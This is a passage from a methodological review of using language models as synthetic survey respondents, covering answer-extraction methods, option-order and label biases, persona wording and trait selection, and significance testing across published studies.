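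On the General Social Survey, a long-running American study, single answers gave divergences of 0.056 to 0.090, while distribution prompts gave 0.011 to 0.023. For an evenly split yes-or-no question, that would mean the error fell from roughly 27–33 percentage points to 12–17. On the World Values Survey, single answers gave divergences of 0.23 to 0.38, and distribution prompts reduced these to 0.037 to 0.046 for three of the four models.

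The program could not read 85% of the output from the fourth model, Llama-3.1-8B, on the World Values Survey. Many of those questions have ten-point scales, and the study capped replies at 100 tokens, which may have cut some lists short. The cap can't be the whole explanation, because 57% of the model's output was also invalid on the General Social Survey, where no question has more than four options. Its divergence of 0.023 on that survey, the top of the range, therefore covers fewer than half of its replies. Claude Haiku 4.5 had 40% invalid output on the World Values Survey, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the larger Llama had none. A researcher who reports only the valid answers could lose most of a sample without readers noticing.

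### Eight methods on the same surveys

The comparison by Ahnert and colleagues covers most of these methods under equal conditions. They took personas and real answers from four surveys:

| Survey | People | Questions | Options |
|---|---|---|---|
| American National Election Studies, 2016 | 4,270 | 1 (vote) | 3 |
| German Longitudinal Election Study, 2017 | 1,976 | 1 (vote) | 9 |
| German Longitudinal Election Study, 2025 | 6,771 | 1 (vote) | 10 |
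| Pew's American Trends Panel, 2021 | 500 | 7 (social change) | 5 |

The ten models came from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 families and had between 1 and 70 billion parameters. Two were Qwen models with reasoning switched on. Each model generated text in two ways, by random sampling and by always choosing the most probable token. Except in the sorting step, every prompt asked the model to act as a political scientist predicting the answer.

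For individuals, the score is an F1 averaged over the options, where 1 means every answer is right. This average gives each option equal weight, so a model can't do well by always naming the largest party. For subgroups, such as women or residents of one state, the score is the total variation distance, where lower is better. The table shows regression estimates for the 8-billion-parameter Llama.

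| Method | Individuals: US 2016 | Germany 2017 | Germany 2025 | Subgroups: US 2016 | Germany 2017 | Germany 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| First token, options only | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Fixed opening | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Restricted choice | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Reasoning, then restricted choice | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
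| Distribution prompt | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Free text, sorted into one option | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Free text, turned into a distribution | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

Restricted choice matched individuals most closely in all three elections, though the other methods that use written output were nearly as close. On the Pew questions, the version with reasoning did best, at 0.16 compared with 0.11 for the first-token method.

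The distribution prompt was the best method overall for subgroups across the four surveys, although its lead over first-token extraction in the American election was not significant. *QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2025), which shares authors and data with this study, compared the distribution prompt with restricted choice. The distribution prompt reduced the distance from the real subgroups by 0.07 in the American election, 0.06 in the 2017 German election and 0.17 on the Pew questions, but made no clear difference in the 2025 German election.

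The methods that pick one option were more stable than the distribution prompt. In the largest models, agreement across option formats was 0.76 for sorted free text, 0.74 for restricted choice and 0.60 for the distribution prompt. In the smallest models, no method scored above 0.34.

Reasoning did not reliably help. Switching it on in the larger Qwen model increased the subgroup distance in all three elections, by 0.02 to 0.08, and the smaller Qwen gave mixed results. These are fairly small open models from 2025, and stronger reasoning models may behave differently. The choice of model also mattered a good deal. Replacing the 8-billion-parameter Llama with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen, without reasoning, reduced the distance by 0.07, 0.11 and 0.17 in the three elections.

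For most purposes, restricted choice is a sensible default when a study needs one answer per person, and a distribution prompt is a sensible default when it needs percentages. Free text took far more computing time and did not consistently improve results.

### Matching text to points on a scale

Similarity rating, which Ahnert and colleagues did not test, is the method used in the Colgate-Palmolive comparison with 9,300 people in 57 product surveys. In *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash take the role of a described consumer, look at a product concept and write briefly how likely that consumer was to buy it. A separate model then turned each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that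 point in similar directions, and the cosine of the angle between two embeddings measures how similar they are.

The researchers wrote five reference statements, one for each point on the scale from "definitely not" to "definitely yes". They measured how similar the reply was to each statement, subtracted the lowest similarity from all five, and rescaled the results to add up to one. For example, if the similarities are 0.62, 0.66, 0.70, 0.78 and 0.74, the reply counts as 0% for point 1, 10% for point 2, 20% for point 3, 40% for point 4 and 30% for point 5. They did this with six sets of statements and averaged the results.

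The subtraction is necessary because embeddings capture the topic of a sentence more strongly than its direction. "It's very likely that I'd buy it" and "It's very unlikely that I'd buy it" have similar embeddings, so without the subtraction the five points would get almost equal shares. It also means that some of the spread in the final distribution comes from the formula, so even an emphatic answer may be divided among several points.

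| GPT-4o, product shown as an image | Distribution similarity | Correlation attainment |
|---|---|---|
| Direct rating from 1 to 5 | 0.26 | 82% |
| Free text, rated by the same model | 0.72 | 85% |
| Free text, similarity rating | 0.88 | 90% |

Distribution similarity is one minus the largest gap between the cumulative shares, so 0.88 means that the share of people at or below any rating was off by at most 12 percentage points in an average survey. Direct ratings did badly because GPT-4o nearly always answered 3, while real consumers mostly chose 4 or 5.

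The claim that the method achieves 90% of human reliability comes from a measure called correlation attainment, which is based on the average scores of the 57 products. It does not mean that 90% of answers were right. Maier and colleagues split each survey's participants into two random halves and correlated the products' average scores in one half with those in the other. They did this 2,000 times, then divided the average correlation between synthetic and human scores by the average correlation between the human halves. The plain correlation between synthetic and human averages was 0.72.

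The human figure is not quite the highest correlation attainable, though they describe it that way, because both halves contain sampling noise and a perfect prediction would contain none. If the two halves correlate at 0.75, a perfect prediction of every product's true appeal would correlate with either half at √0.75, or 0.87, and would score 115%. A score of 90% therefore leaves more than 10 percentage points for improvement.

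All nine authors work for PyMC Labs, a consultancy, or for Colgate-Palmolive, so both employers have a commercial interest in the method. They acknowledge that they adjusted the reference statements by hand to suit these 57 surveys, so its performance on other surveys is uncertain. The synthetic consumers reproduced differences by age and income fairly well, but did not consistently reproduce those by gender, region or ethnicity. The advantage of similarity ratings in ranking products depended on the set-up. When GPT-4o received a text description instead of the image, direct ratings reached 90% and similarity ratings 83%. On a second question, about the product's relevance, Gemini's own ratings of its text ranked products better than similarity ratings did (91% against 82%).

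Vera Pichardo's tests suggest that similarity rating is a rather crude way to interpret individual answers. It matched the expected rating in 65% to 67% of cases, compared with 87% for Claude, and its accuracy ranged from 33% to 90% depending on the subject. Reference statements in everyday language did 29 percentage points better than those in formal survey wording. The main set had only 69 cases, but a gap that large is a good reason to test new statements before using them.

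### Errors that remain

A better extraction method can recover misread answers and minority opinions that single answers leave out, but it can't supply information about respondents that the model lacks. Maier and colleagues had Gemini rate products without any persona. The distributions became more realistic, with a similarity of 0.91, and the average purchase intent matched the real figure of 4.0. But correlation attainment fell from 92% to 50%, even with the best set of reference statements. A realistic distribution is therefore weak evidence that a silicon sample can be used to distinguish good products from bad ones.

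The same caution applies to differences between groups, which the models of Chen and colleagues exaggerated under both prompt formats.

Distribution prompts are also limited when a study concerns how opinions relate to each other. Suppose a persona has a 50% chance of favouring higher taxes and a 50% chance of favouring more immigration. If the researcher draws each answer separately, about a quarter of the synthetic respondents with that persona will favour both, whatever the real figure is. Among real people with the same traits, those who favour one may be much more likely to favour the other. Putting all the questions in one prompt lets later answers depend on earlier ones. When Kreutner and colleagues did this with 16 ratings of social groups, the largest Llama model's subgroup distributions came about 8% closer to the real ones. It would take a separate test to show whether the relations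 between the answers also became more realistic.

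## Sensitivity to option order, labels and question wording

However a researcher extracts an answer, it is an answer to one version of the question, with a particular option order, set of labels and wording. Another team could reasonably have chosen a different version, and a synthetic respondent's answer should not change if the meaning is the same. The flip rate is the share of answers that change when a researcher alters the prompt without changing its meaning.

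Take a fixed persona and an invented question, "How much do you trust your local council?", with the options (A) A great deal, (B) Somewhat, (C) Not much, (D) Not at all and (E) Don't know. Researchers have tested changes like these:

| Change | New version |
|---|---|
| Reversed options | (A) Not at all, (B) Not much, (C) Somewhat, (D) A great deal, (E) Don't know |
| New labels | 1 to 5 in place of A to E |
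| Reversed scale | 1 now means "not at all" and 4 "a great deal", where 1 used to mean "a great deal" |
| No "don't know" | option E disappears |
| Paraphrase | "How much confidence do you have in your local council?" |
| Typing error | "How much do you trsut your local council?" |

Unlike the other changes, removing "don't know" takes away a possible answer, so some change in the results is legitimate. When the options are reversed in the table, the letters stay in place, so "A great deal" gets both a new position and a new label. Listing "4 = Not at all" first and "1 = A great deal" last would instead change only the position.

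### Census questions and the letter A

In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) asked 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a yearly survey by the US Census Bureau, about facts such as sex, health insurance and income. The models included GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-4 and several versions of Llama. The prompts described no persona, and the researchers used first-token extraction, keeping the whole distribution.

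Americans split almost evenly when a survey asks their sex, but most answer "no" when it asks whether they gave birth in the past year. The base models' answers were about equally spread out on both questions. The spread depended on the model's size and hardly at all on the question, which made the researchers suspect that something other than the questions' content was producing the answers.

They measured the preference for the label A as

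A-bias = P(A) − 1/k,

where P(A) is the average probability of A over all orders of the options, and k is the number of options. A model without this preference scores 0. Suppose a model gives A 80% of the probability whichever sex stands beside it, so that its A-bias is 0.30. With "(A) Male (B) Female" it appears to describe a population that is 80% male. With the options swapped, the same model appears to describe one that is 80% female.

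All the models had substantial A-bias, a tendency to choose the option labeled "A". The bias was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, and instruction tuning made little difference. Swapping the options on the question about sex could change GPT-2's responses from mostly male to mostly female.

To remove this effect, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged each model's answers over every order of the options, or over a large sample of orders when there were too many to test them all. Base models of every size then gave nearly equal probability to every option on every question. The imaginary model with 80% on A would do the same, since its two results average to 50%. Instruction-tuned models varied more between questions but were still closer to an equal split than to the census. GPT-4 was the most similar to the human data, but it was closer to the census than to an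 equal split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

When the prompt doesn't describe the person, an even split is a fair answer to a question about sex, but not to one about giving birth in the past year, where anyone with a rough idea of the population would guess "no".

### Why some groups seemed to be well represented

This result undermines a popular way of identifying whose opinions a model holds, which is to compare its answers with those of demographic groups. Santurkar and colleagues, who created OpinionQA, used this method and found base models closest to people with lower incomes, political moderates, and Protestants or Roman Catholics, and far from people over 65 and the widowed. These findings don't establish that the training text contained more from the first set of people.

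A model that always answers 50/50 has an error of 5 percentage points for a group that divides 55/45 and 40 points for one that divides 90/10. It therefore seems to represent the first group much better, although random answers would get the same score. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in the census data, in the Pew surveys behind OpinionQA and in a set of international surveys. Among the income, political and religious groups, those that Santurkar and colleagues had found closest to the models were the ones whose answers were closest to an equal split. People over 65 and the widowed had answers furthest from an equal split among the age and marital groups.

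The similarity scores therefore mostly measured how divided each group was. Three of the largest chat models did not follow this pattern before the researchers randomised the option order, so the pattern may be weaker in today's systems. But the warning also applies to silicon samples, because a persona from an evenly divided group can score well even if the description has no effect on the model.

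### Labels, positions and exam habits

A model may choose option A because of its letter or because it comes first. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues separated these two effects in five model families by shuffling labels as well as options, so that option B might appear above option A. Using 3,000 random arrangements for each model and question, they found statistically significant label bias and position bias on most questions. Label bias was more common and persisted in larger models, while position bias weakened more clearly with size.

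The researchers suspected that models often chose the label A because it is a common first word in English sentences. To test this, they replaced the label B with I, which is even more common, and the small models switched their preference to I. They then tried R, S, N and other letters of similar frequency. The preference for a label became somewhat less widespread, but models relied more on the position of the options, so relabelling them doesn't solve the problem.

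Exam-style data is a third proposed cause. To answer a multiple-choice question, a model has to link each letter to the text beside it, which it can learn to do from tests such as MMLU. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that small models have strong A-bias because only sufficiently large models acquire this skill. A model without it has little basis for choosing an answer except the letter and its position in the list.

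Even a model that is good at multiple-choice questions may answer surveys less consistently than exams. Knowing the right answer can outweigh a slight preference for a label, but an opinion question has no right answer, so that preference may determine the response. This is an inference, but it fits Wang and colleagues' finding that models copied the sample answer "C" when answering opinion questions.

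### Ten changes to the World Values Survey

The census test relied on first-token extraction, which in some models is more sensitive to option order than the written reply. A later study, *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses* (Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier, 2025), searched written replies for the chosen label and still found large effects. It made ten kinds of changes to 62 questions from the World Values Survey and put each version to nine instruction-tuned models 25 times, for a total of 167,400 simulated interviews, again without personas.

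The table shows, for five of the models, how many questions had exactly the same distribution of 25 answers before and after each change.

| Change | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed options | 50% | 69% | 68% | 32% | 8% |
| No "don't know" | 73% | 76% | 81% | 48% | 39% |
| Swapped letters | 76% | 73% | 65% | 65% | 31% |
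| Neighbouring-key errors | 58% | 66% | 60% | 45% | 23% |
| Synonyms | 58% | 60% | 71% | 55% | 32% |
| Paraphrase | 66% | 55% | 53% | 44% | 16% |
| Paraphrase and reversed options | 44% | 24% | 45% | 40% | 10% |

Reversing the answer options and paraphrasing the question together disrupted responses most in Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini and Mistral, while reversal alone disrupted them more in the other two models. Gemini kept the same distribution on 69% of questions after a reversal, 55% after a paraphrase and 24% after both. Tests that make one change at a time may therefore understate how much results from two independently written questionnaires would differ. Most models also did worse on ten-point scales than on four-point ones.

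The measure is very strict because a model whose answers vary from run to run will rarely produce the same 25 answers twice, even to an identical prompt. The study did not rerun the original questions to measure how often it does. The smallest Llama model scored near zero on most changes, but its answers were also the most random, so its score is weak evidence of sensitivity to wording. Mistral's results on the ten-point questions are easier to interpret because it gave the same answer in all 25 runs of each question, so any difference is a real change of answer.

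This study reversed the order of the options but kept each option's number the same, which isolates the effect of position. All nine models chose the originally first option more often when it came last. The increase was 5% in the smallest Llama, 27% in Gemini and 118% in the 70-billion-parameter Llama. In Llama 3.1 8B, the option became more than 20 times as common, partly because the model had rarely chosen it before. Its original share must have been under 5%, since the share after the reversal cannot exceed 100%.

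Reversing the answer options also moved "don't know" from the end of the list to the beginning, and the combined share of "don't know" and invalid replies fell from 40% to 8% in Qwen and from 19% to 2% in Llama 3.1 8B. These shares mostly reflect the position of "don't know" in the list, so they are a poor measure of uncertainty among synthetic respondents.

Removing "don't know" altogether could hide a refusal. With the option available, Qwen failed to give an answer on the scale in 91% of interviews on questions about elections. Without it, Qwen gave one every time. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that adding an option for indifference also changed results. An earlier study had asked models to choose between outcomes such as saving ten lives in the United States or ten in Nigeria. Its main findings did not replicate when models could also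 answer that they were indifferent.

### Comparison with human respondents

People are also sensitive to how a survey presents a question. They tend to favour early options when they read a list and later ones when an interviewer reads it aloud. If language models had the same tendencies to the same degree, researchers could use them to find faulty questions before a real survey. Simulated respondents given the questions in their original form would then also reproduce the distortions in the human survey data used as a benchmark.

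According to Rupprecht and colleagues, Tjuatja and colleagues were among the first to test systematically whether language models react to changes in survey questions as people do. They looked for known human tendencies, such as agreeing with a statement whatever it says, favouring options because of their position, and choosing the middle of the scale when there is no "don't know" option. The nine models they tested generally did not behave like people, especially those trained on human ratings of their replies. Even when a model's answers shifted in the same direction as people's, it also reacted to changes that make no significant difference to people.

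The later results make a more detailed comparison possible:

| Change | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed options | favour early options when reading, later ones when listening | favoured later options in written answers, and often the label A in first-token tests |
| No "don't know" | some move towards the middle | larger models changed little; Qwen and Llama 3.1 8B moved slightly towards the middle |
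| Added middle option | many choose it | all nine moved towards the centre when a four-point scale gained a fifth point; results on other scales were mixed |
| Typing errors | usually no effect | changed the results on a quarter to a half of questions in the two largest models |

The typing-error comparison is a little unfair because some of the altered questions were hard to read. In one example, random letters replaced the right ones in half of the words, which might well slow a person down. The difference on option order is more serious. Prompts are written, so the natural comparison is with people who read the questionnaire, and their bias runs in the opposite direction to the models'. Rupprecht and colleagues liken the models to people in oral surveys, whose bias runs in the same direction, but this doesn't establish whether it is the same size.

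In Rupprecht and colleagues' findings, only the shift towards an added middle option matches the human tendency across all nine models, and only on one length of scale. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) overstates these findings when it summarises them as sensitivity that mirrors human response biases. Survey methodologists know roughly how people react to a given format, but they can't use that knowledge to correct a model's answers.

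### Order effects with personas

A persona might make answers more stable by giving the model more to go on than an option's letter or position. Chen and colleagues tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which are much newer than the models above. They kept the persona fixed and reversed the order of the options. They also ran the original prompt twice, because some answers change by chance at a temperature of 1.

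| Share of answers that changed | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompt, run again (General Social Survey) | 1.1% | 2.6% |
| Reversed options (General Social Survey) | 9.8% | 10.8% |
| Reversed options (World Values Survey) | 14.3% | 22.6% |

On the General Social Survey, reversal changed about nine times as many of Sonnet's answers as a rerun did, and about four times as many of Haiku's. These personas included political views and party, so even fairly informative descriptions did not remove the problem. The higher rates on the World Values Survey come from what the study calls a spot-check. They are probably due in part to that survey's long scales, on which a move from 6 to 7 counts as a change.

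The flip rate is the most by which a topline can move. A flip rate of 10% moves the topline by 10 points only if every switch goes in the same direction, since switches in opposite directions cancel out.

Reversing the option order also raised the share of real respondents whose exact answer Haiku matched, from 58.7% to 60.6%. A simple table of the usual answers of people with similar traits matched 58.9%, so Haiku did slightly worse than the table with the original order and better with the reversed one. Both differences are small enough to be chance, but a paper that tried only one order could have reported either result.

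*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) found much larger effects in a small model, Phi-3-mini. The model answered 193 World Values Survey questions as members of ten groups, such as Germans, women or conservatives. Williams and colleagues reversed the scale for half of the answers, then converted all answers back to the original direction on a range from 0 to 1. Each group's average answer was between 0.44 and about 0.50 with the original order and between 0.25 and 0.27 with the reversed one. The shift was towards options late in the list and ranged from 0.17 for conservatives to 0.23 for older people. Williams and colleagues remark that order effects among people are generally modest.

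The gap between the two orders was about three times the largest gap between any two groups. This comparison is rough because averaging over many questions hides disagreements on particular ones. The prompt may have added to the effect. It contained a sample answer numbered 4 under a four-point scale, and a model that copied the number would seem to prefer the last option.

Large models are also sensitive to response format. Khan and colleagues gave 180 questions with four-point scales to five of them, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. They used no personas in this test, but varied the direction of the scale and whether the model had to answer with a number or with the full text of the option. They ran each question three times at a temperature of 0, which leaves little room for chance. The average shift from changing the format was often larger than the standard deviation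 among human answers from 15 countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. A study of national values could therefore place the same model nearer to a different country by numbering the scale the other way.

### Averaging over orders

The usual remedy is to present the options in several orders and average the results. A researcher can show each persona every order or one chosen at random, as Morris did with the synthetic version of the Verasight poll. Random assignment requires no extra queries and keeps a preference for the first or last option from pushing the topline in one direction, but each individual answer still depends on order as much as before.

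Averaging over every possible option order soon requires a very large number of prompts, since five options have 120 orders and ten have more than 3.6 million. A rating scale makes sense only forwards or backwards, so two versions are enough. However, the middle option stays in the middle in both, so reversing the scale can't reveal whether a model favours that position.

Averaging over option orders doesn't necessarily recover the answers the model would give without position bias. Suppose a model without this bias would answer "yes" to a yes-or-no question 70% of the time, but listing an option last multiplies its odds by 20. The model then answers "yes" 98% of the time when "yes" comes last and 10% when it comes first. The average is 54%, not 70%. The stronger the position bias, the closer the average gets to 50%.

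An average of 50% across both option orders can come from a model that divides its answers evenly in each order or from one that always chooses the last option. The second model's answers contain no information about opinion, but their average looks like that of a divided public. Publishing the result for each order beside the average would distinguish the two cases.

Averaging over wordings has a similar weakness. *The Generation Gap* (2024) asked language models 249 World Values Survey questions using eight different prompts and got inconsistent answers to 56.3% of the questions. But on 95.5% of the questions, more than half of the answers fell on the same option or one next to it, and the study used the average of the eight answers as a representative value. Averaging this way is reasonable on a ten-point scale, but on a question with only "agree" and "disagree", the neighbouring option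 is the opposite opinion.

Averaging also doesn't correct the relations between answers. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had models fill in the whole census questionnaire, with each answer depending on the model's earlier ones, and generated 100,000 completed forms per model (500 for GPT-4). A classifier trained to tell these forms from real ones was right more than 90% of the time for every model, with or without randomised option order. Williams and colleagues mixed both scale directions equally in their main analysis and then checked which questions rose and fell together across the ten groups. The pattern in the persona answers had a correlation of only 0.16 with the pattern in the real ones, while the patterns from two random halves of the real respondents had a correlation of 0.999.

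## Sensitivity to how the persona is written

Rewriting the persona can change the results even when the question, the answer options and their order stay the same. The invented persona of a woman from Ohio, for example, began with "You are" and ended with her usual vote. It could instead have put the vote first, listed her traits as bullet points or described her in the third person, all without adding or removing information. Researchers also choose which information to include, such as her income, because there is no agreed list of traits for a persona.

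### The order of the traits

Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes*, varied only the order of the traits in the persona prompt. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the demographic traits and ideology of 200 respondents from the 2021 Cooperative Election Study, a large American academic survey, in 100 random orders. For each order, they calculated the percentage of synthetic respondents who supported each of 30 policies. The table shows the range and standard deviation of support across the 100 orders, in percentage points, for five of the policies.

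| Policy | Lowest support | Highest support | Range | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More border patrols | 32.1% | 38.1% | 5.9 | 1.3 |
| Ban on assault rifles | 50.3% | 59.4% | 9.1 | 1.9 |
| Joining the Trans-Pacific Partnership | 44.4% | 58.4% | 13.9 | 2.8 |
| Less spending on police | 36.2% | 52.3% | 16.1 | 3.4 |
| Abortion only for rape, incest or danger to the mother's life | 21.2% | 41.1% | 19.9 | 4.0 |

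The first and last rows show the smallest and largest effects. Changing the order of traits moved the results over a range of more than 10 points on 13 of the 30 questions. About a third of the sample wanted to spend less on police with one order, and a small majority did with another. The range grows with the number of orders tried, so the standard deviation, which was about 2 points on a typical question, is a better guide to the error a researcher risks by using a single order.

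The paper is an unfinished draft with several empty sections. It does not report how much the toplines vary between runs with the same order, so some of the spread may be chance. If each synthetic respondent gave its less likely answer 10% of the time, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 2 points in a sample of 200. The typical result is therefore weak evidence of an order effect.

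However, chance can't explain the largest results. At 31% support, independent random answers from 200 respondents have a standard deviation of at most √(0.31 × 0.69 / 200), or 3.3 points. The abortion question in the last row had a standard deviation of 4.0 points. Three other questions exceeded the maximum for their own level of support. Order almost certainly mattered on those four questions, at least in GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model by 2026.

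### The same traits in another form

Chen and colleagues add the missing control and use much newer models. They rewrote a bulleted profile as a single sentence beginning "a person with" and gave both versions to Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. About 9% of the answers to the General Social Survey changed, several times as many as when they ran the same prompt twice. Reversing the answer options changed only slightly more answers than rewriting the persona did.

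This 9% is a flip rate, so it can't be compared directly with the ranges for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Chen and colleagues don't report how far the toplines moved. Their test shows that recent models still react to the form of a persona, but leaves open whether those models' toplines vary as widely as GPT-3.5 Turbo's.

Published studies differ a good deal in how they write personas. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, examined the prompts of 47 papers and identified three common ways of assigning the role. The prompt can address the model directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), describe someone in the third person ("Think of a Hispanic woman"), or give the model an interview to continue, in which the respondent has already answered questions about race and gender. The traits can be described plainly, as in these examples, labelled by category ("a person of gender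 'female'"), or implied by a name such as "Ms. Garcia".

Lutz and colleagues tested nine types of persona prompt on five open instruction-tuned models. The models answered 100 Pew questions as members of eight groups defined by race and gender. Writing the prompt as an interview and indicating the group through a name both brought the answers closer to those of the real groups and reduced the differences in accuracy between groups. The smallest model, OLMo-2-7B, performed best, ahead of Llama-3.3-70B, which is ten times larger.

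A possible reason is that explicit labels evoke stereotypes. A phrase like "Hispanic woman" may appear mostly in text about Hispanic women as a group, while a surname appears in text on many subjects. Lutz and colleagues also had the models write self-descriptions and short social media profiles, which were less stereotyped with interview-style prompts and with names in place of explicit labels. Although every prompt was in English, up to 10.5% of the texts for Hispanic personas were not, compared with at most 0.8% for the other racial groups.

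The advantage of names is probably hard to use in practice, because a surname and a title can suggest ethnicity and gender but not income, education or party. The survey results also rest mainly on first-token probabilities, though Lutz and colleagues compared these with written answers. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (Fröhling, Rupprecht et al., 2026) reports few consistent findings across studies of persona format. It cites one study, on annotating and generating text, in which stating the traits worked better than implying them with a name. Researchers cannot safely adopt any format without testing it.

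### Which traits to include

Taday Morocho and colleagues found that personas added almost nothing to the accuracy of two small models. The difference was not statistically significant across more than 70,000 respondent-question pairs, even when near misses on a rating scale earned partial credit.

Average accuracy was stable, but accuracy on individual questions and within groups shifted. Most questions showed little change, while a few showed a lot. With personas, the Llama model's share of exact matches rose from 34.7% to 36.6% among people with low incomes but fell from 37.9% to 36.7% among those with medium incomes. The largest shifts were mostly in very small groups, some with fewer than 20 people, where chance has the most influence.

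In the study by Fröhling and colleagues, by contrast, personas improved the results however the researchers chose the traits. They used four surveys from the United States and Germany, with 20 questions from each, and six open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters. Every persona had five traits, which most of the methods selected afresh for each question from everything else in the survey. That could include a person's behaviour and other opinions. The methods were:

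| Method | How it chooses five traits |
|---|---|
| Correlation | the survey answers most strongly correlated with answers to the target question |
| Feature importance | the answers most useful to a random forest, a standard statistical prediction method |
| Similar wording | the questions closest in meaning to the target question |
| Variation | the questions on which people differ most, whatever the target |
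| Model's choice | the model picks five from a list of all questions |
| Model's scores | the model rates each question's importance from 0 to 100 |

Correlation and feature importance worked best for selecting persona traits. Both methods that relied on the model did worse, and their selections varied between runs. Even the largest Llama model chose the same trait as most important in only 58% of runs.

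The benefit of personas also depended on how divided people were. For questions with unordered answers, Fröhling and colleagues measured this with normalised entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ / log₂ n,

where pᵢ is the share of people choosing option i and n is the number of options. On a yes-or-no question it is 1 for a 50/50 split, 0.47 for 90/10 and 0 if everyone agrees. For rating scales they used a related measure that takes account of how far apart the answers are. With personas, the models came closer to the real distribution on divisive questions than on those where most people agree. Without personas, it was the other way round.

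Part of that pattern is nearly automatic. Without personas, every prompt is the same and the model tends to repeat one answer, which matches the public well only when most people agree. Almost any set of traits that differs between prompts will spread the answers out. Comparing whole distributions also ignores who gave which answer, so randomly shuffling the simulated answers among respondents would not change the score. Taday Morocho and colleagues compared answers person by person, so a wider spread would not by itself improve the result.

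The two studies are therefore compatible. They used different traits and measures, and a persona can improve a topline without making individual answers more accurate. Spread probably doesn't explain all of the gains, though, because all six methods produced varied personas and correlation still did better than most of them.

The two best methods need real answers to the question the researcher wants to simulate. For a new question, Fröhling and colleagues suggest using existing data on a similar one. They also cite research showing that adding more traits doesn't make up for choosing them poorly. In one study, a person's three most relevant past opinions worked as well as demographics, ideology and 16 randomly chosen opinions combined. In another, which used tasks with right answers, irrelevant details such as a favourite colour lowered accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. On political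 questions, party and ideology are the obvious traits to keep, and Shor and colleagues cite earlier research in which a model did worse without them.

### Why a larger sample does not help

When all the synthetic respondents share one persona template, its wording causes an error common to all of them, and a larger sample doesn't correct it.

Let p be the topline, n the number of synthetic respondents, σ the standard deviation of the topline across equally reasonable wordings, and k the number of wordings among which the researcher divides the sample. The standard error is then roughly

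√(p(1 − p)/n + σ²/k).

With 2,000 respondents and a topline of 50%, the first term alone gives an error of 1.1 points. Suppose σ is 3 points, which is between the typical and the largest value for trait order in GPT-3.5 Turbo. With a single wording, the total error is √(1.1² + 3²), or 3.2 points.

| Respondents | Sampling error alone | Total with one wording | Total with ten wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
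| 200 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 3.7 |
| 2,000 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| 20,000 | 0.4 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

With one wording, the total standard error never falls below 3 points, however large the sample. A researcher who ignored the error from wording would report a margin of error of plus or minus 2.2 points for the sample of 2,000, when it should be 6.3. Dividing the same 2,000 respondents among ten wordings cuts the standard error by more than half and requires no extra queries. Giving each respondent a randomly chosen wording from a large set would reduce it further. Averaging over wordings does not reduce the error they all share, such as error from a political leaning of the model.

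### Testing for a difference when the wording varies

Shared wording also makes standard significance tests misleading. Companies use synthetic respondents to compare two advertisements or products. The sign test, a common way to analyse such data, counts how many personas prefer the first option to the second and calculates how often coin tosses would produce a count at least that lopsided. It assumes that each persona is independent evidence.

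Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, checked the assumption with ten models from the Mistral 3 and Qwen 3 families. They wrote 50 versions of a customer's wish to buy sneakers ("I'm looking to purchase some new trainers") and asked personas whether they would be interested in the product too. They split the versions into two sets and compared the sets as if they were different messages. Both sets describe sneakers, so a valid test at the 5% level should report a difference in about 5% of trials.

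With five wordings per set and five repeats of each, the sign test reported a difference for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model in 28% of trials with 10 personas and 71% with 50. Adding personas made the result worse because they all saw the same sentences. A phrase that happens to make a purchase sound attractive shifts many personas in the same direction, and the sign test counts each of them as independent confirmation.

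Helm and Priebe propose a permutation test that treats the wording, instead of the persona, as the unit of evidence:

1. For each pair of wordings, calculate the difference between the two messages, averaged over all personas.
2. Average these differences over all pairs to get the observed effect.
3. Flip the sign of each pair's difference at random and average again. Repeat this many times.
4. The p-value is the share of these random averages that are at least as far from zero as the observed effect.

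If the messages are equivalent, swapping their labels makes no difference, so the observed effect should look like a typical random one. In the sneaker test, this method reported a false difference in at most 8% of trials for every model and set-up listed.

The test needs at least six pairs to detect a difference at the 5% level. Five pairs allow only 32 combinations of signs, and at least two of these are always as extreme as the observed result, so the exact p-value can't fall below 6.25%. This contradicts Helm and Priebe's claim that with enough personas the test will detect any real difference, whatever the number of wordings. They did report detections with five, presumably because they estimated p-values from random sign flips instead of working through all 32 combinations.

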